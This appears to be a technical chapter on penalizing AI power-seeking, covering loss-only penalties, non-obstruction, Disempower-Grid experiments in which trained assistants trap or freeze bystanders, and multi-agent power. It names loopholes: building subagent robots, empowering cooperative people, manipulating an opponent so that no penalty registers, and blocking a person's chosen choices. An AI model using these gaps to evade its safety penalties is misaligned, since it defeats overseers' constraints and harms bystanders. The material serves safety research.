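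The formula compares the final state with the starting state, which causes less trouble here than it did for a penalty on every change. The AI no longer has a reason to stop people from learning, but it does have a reason to prevent any decline in someone's power, even one that person has chosen. Giving away savings leaves a person with fewer options, so the AI could avoid a penalty by blocking the transfer. An inaction baseline avoids this, because the person would have given the money away even if the AI had done nothing.

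Alamdari and colleagues also point out that the AI might never finish its task, in order to put off the penalty. They prove that an optimal AI will finish if it loses some reward at every step, doesn't discount the future, and can finish from every state.

### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed a stricter condition in 2020 called non-obstruction. An AI meets it for a set of goals if switching the AI on doesn't make a person worse at achieving any of them:

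V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in the set

V_P is the return the person would get for goal P by following the plan they would actually make for it, so it accounts for the person's limited skill. A loss-only penalty lets an AI cause a loss if the task reward is high enough, whereas non-obstruction forbids the loss.

Turner illustrates the condition with a game in which the person chooses between donuts and dogs if the AI is off, and the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs if it is on. An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs anyone who would rather have a dog, and any other fixed choice obstructs somebody too. An AI that gave the person some money and shut itself down would leave the choice with them. The condition also covers manipulation. If a shopper asks an AI for advice and ends up with blue shoes no matter what they wanted beforehand, the AI has obstructed most of the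 preferences they might have had.

Turner meant this as a way to understand why people want to be able to correct an AI, not as a rule for the AI to follow. A rule like this would be very rigid. The AI couldn't reduce someone's prospects for one goal by 1 to raise their prospects for many others by 10 each. It also couldn't persuade someone to think longer before committing to a narrow plan they will regret, if the delay would slightly reduce what they could achieve for the plan's goal. Turner's answer was to allow a small margin. If the AI only had to preserve 98% of what the person could achieve for each goal, it could recommend the delay.

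The case where the AI is off also needs a sensible definition. If people would respond to the first AI being off by switching on a second one that ruins everything, hardly anything the first one does counts as obstruction. Turner suggests asking what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses non-obstruction alongside shutdown instructability, a condition it shows leads to appropriate shutdown behaviour and preserves human autonomy. Shutdown is an important test for loss-only penalties. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a penalty on falls in the AI's own attainable utility failed this test. A penalty on people's losses can pass it if "the AI is off" is on their list of goals, because disabling a person's off-switch would leave them unable to achieve that goal.

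### How often does help for one person cost another?

Yang and colleagues' gridworlds, which they call Disempower-Grid, provide the most direct evidence on how often an assistant reduces a bystander's power. Their measure is itself a loss relative to a baseline:

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

J_B adds up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. If D_B is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander relative to a reference assistant that acts at random. To estimate empowerment at each step, the researchers simulate one action by the bystander followed by two steps in which everyone moves at random, then calculate how much knowing that first action helps predict where the bystander ends up.

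Each world is a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander plan paths to their own goal squares, and each goal moves to a new square once its owner reaches it. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and tested two training objectives on each layout. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

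| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers and pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for assistants that could move only adjacent boxes, where the differences could be due to chance, but gave different results for more capable assistants. The researchers think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, which it could remove by freezing the bystander. An assistant's ability to do harm therefore mattered less than whether its objective gave it a reason to do harm.

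The assistants disempowered bystanders in several ways. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed some toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another rearranged the boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. The third left the bystander trapped in a corner.

The trapped bystander shows how much the baseline matters. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander, so leaving the box in place counts as a loss in Disempower-Grid, though it wouldn't with an inaction baseline. A random assistant with the power to freeze will also sometimes freeze the bystander, which lowers the standard that the trained assistant has to meet. This may have helped keep the rate at 27% for the assistant that maximized the user's empowerment.

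Yang and colleagues' joint objective, the equally weighted sum of the two people's empowerment, undid some of this damage but left the user worse off. They tested it on a separate set of layouts in which each person had to pick up a key before entering their goal, and it also helped bystanders reach more goals.

A loss-only penalty would require less of the assistant. The joint objective keeps rewarding the assistant for empowering the bystander, even when this leaves the user worse off, whereas a loss-only penalty has no effect once the bystander is back at the baseline. The user might therefore lose less under a loss-only penalty, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this. They note that the joint objective requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic with many bystanders. A loss-only penalty based on empowerment would have the same problem.

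### When one agent's gain is another's loss

In the earlier comparison of five actions, a penalty that counted only losses of power missed both the AI taking resources for itself and the AI equipping the operator. It registered the transfer from bystander to operator only because the bystander lost power. Such a penalty can therefore detect laundering only if someone loses power when the recipient gains it.

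Game theory gives one case in which somebody must. Jacob Stavrianos and Turner, writing as midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, define a player's power as the best expected reward the player could get, averaged over the goals the player might have, if everyone else kept to their present strategies. They then consider constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. They prove that

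Σ_i POWER(i) ≥ c

and that the two sides are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The proof is short. Each player's power is at least as large as the reward the player actually expects, and those expected rewards add up to c. The total exceeds c only if someone is playing worse than they could.

Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 if the sides match, and the second wins 1 if they differ, so c is 1. If both choose at random, neither can raise their expected winnings above 1/2, and their power adds up to 1. If both always show heads, the first already wins 1 and the second could win 1 by switching to tails, so each has a power of 1, for a total of 2.

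As long as everyone plays an equilibrium both before and after the AI acts, total power stays at c. If the AI or its operator gains 2 units, the others must lose at least 2 between them, so a loss-only penalty will apply.

Penalizing only losses of power can miss cases where an AI gains power by making someone else play badly. Suppose the AI is the first player and both sides are choosing at random. The AI then talks its opponent into always showing heads. The AI could now win every round, so its power rises from 1/2 to 1. The opponent's power stays at 1/2 because the AI is still choosing at random, so the loss-only penalty is zero. If the AI then shows heads every time, the opponent loses every round, yet their measured power rises to 1 because they could win by switching. If power were instead measured using a model of the opponent's actual habits, theirs would be 0 and the loss would show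 up.

Most real situations aren't constant-sum. If an AI builds a robot from spare parts or works out a new chemical process, it gains abilities that nobody else had. Stavrianos and Turner expect power to be scarce in a wider range of games, but they have proved it only for constant-sum ones. They suspect that when all players want the same thing, they can all have as much power as possible at once. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up, hypothesizes that power becomes scarcer as players' interests diverge. It proposes a way to measure that divergence but doesn't establish that power becomes scarcer as it grows.

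A loss-only penalty also applies to some kinds of help when what people want is scarce. Suppose a tutor prepares a student for an entrance exam with a fixed number of places. The other applicants' chances of a place fall, in total, by as much as the student's chance rises. The penalty treats this like any other loss, so an AI would be penalized for helping someone apply for a job or win a contract, even though most people regard the competition as fair.

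### Adding a penalty on the AI's own power

The obvious repair is to penalize people's losses together with any change in the AI's own power:

Penalty = λ_A Σ_k |V_k^AI(s) − V_k^AI(s′)| + λ_H Σ_i w_i Σ_k max(V_k^i(s′) − V_k^i(s), 0)

The symbols mean the same as in the all-agent penalty, except that i now covers only people. The first term counts both rises and falls, so avoiding shutdown is still penalized. With two separate weights, designers can allow the AI some equipment without lowering the penalty for harming people.

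The table shows this penalty for the five actions, with every weight set to 1, and for a sixth in which the AI builds a robot with 3 bits of power. In the last column, the first term also covers every machine the AI might use.

| What the AI does | Loss-only penalty | Combined penalty | Combined, with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes resources for itself | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Equips the operator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
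| Publishes a tool for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves ability from bystander to operator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disables shared infrastructure | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Builds a robot | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The combined penalty applies when the AI takes resources for itself, and still doesn't penalize the public tool. But unless it also covers other machines, the AI can build the robot without penalty, as Armstrong showed with the subagent example. If it does cover them, designers must again decide which machines count, but the AI still isn't penalized for teaching. In the tutor example, designers can now set the weight on machines' power high enough to deter building the robot, however many students the tutor has.

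The main remaining gap is that the AI can empower people who serve its goal. If it equips a cooperative person instead of building the robot, the penalty can be zero at any weight. The first term narrows this gap a little, because if the person would do whatever the AI asked, the AI's own attainable utility rises and the penalty applies. The penalty doesn't apply if the person would do what the AI wants without being asked, or has already settled on a plan that suits the AI and won't take further instructions.

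Small side effects remain a problem too. Suppose an AI's timetable slightly changes the lives of a million people, raising the attainable utility of half of them by 0.001 and lowering that of the other half by the same amount. A penalty on every change would total 1,000, and a penalty on losses alone would still total 500. Comparing expected attainable utilities would help here too, as long as the AI can't predict who will gain and who will lose.

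The second term can penalize an operator's misuse of power before it happens, if the AI predicts it. Suppose an AI gives its operator control of a town's water supply, and there is a 1% chance that the operator will cut off 10,000 residents, reducing each resident's power by 3 bits. The expected loss is 300 bits, enough to outweigh the benefit of most tasks.
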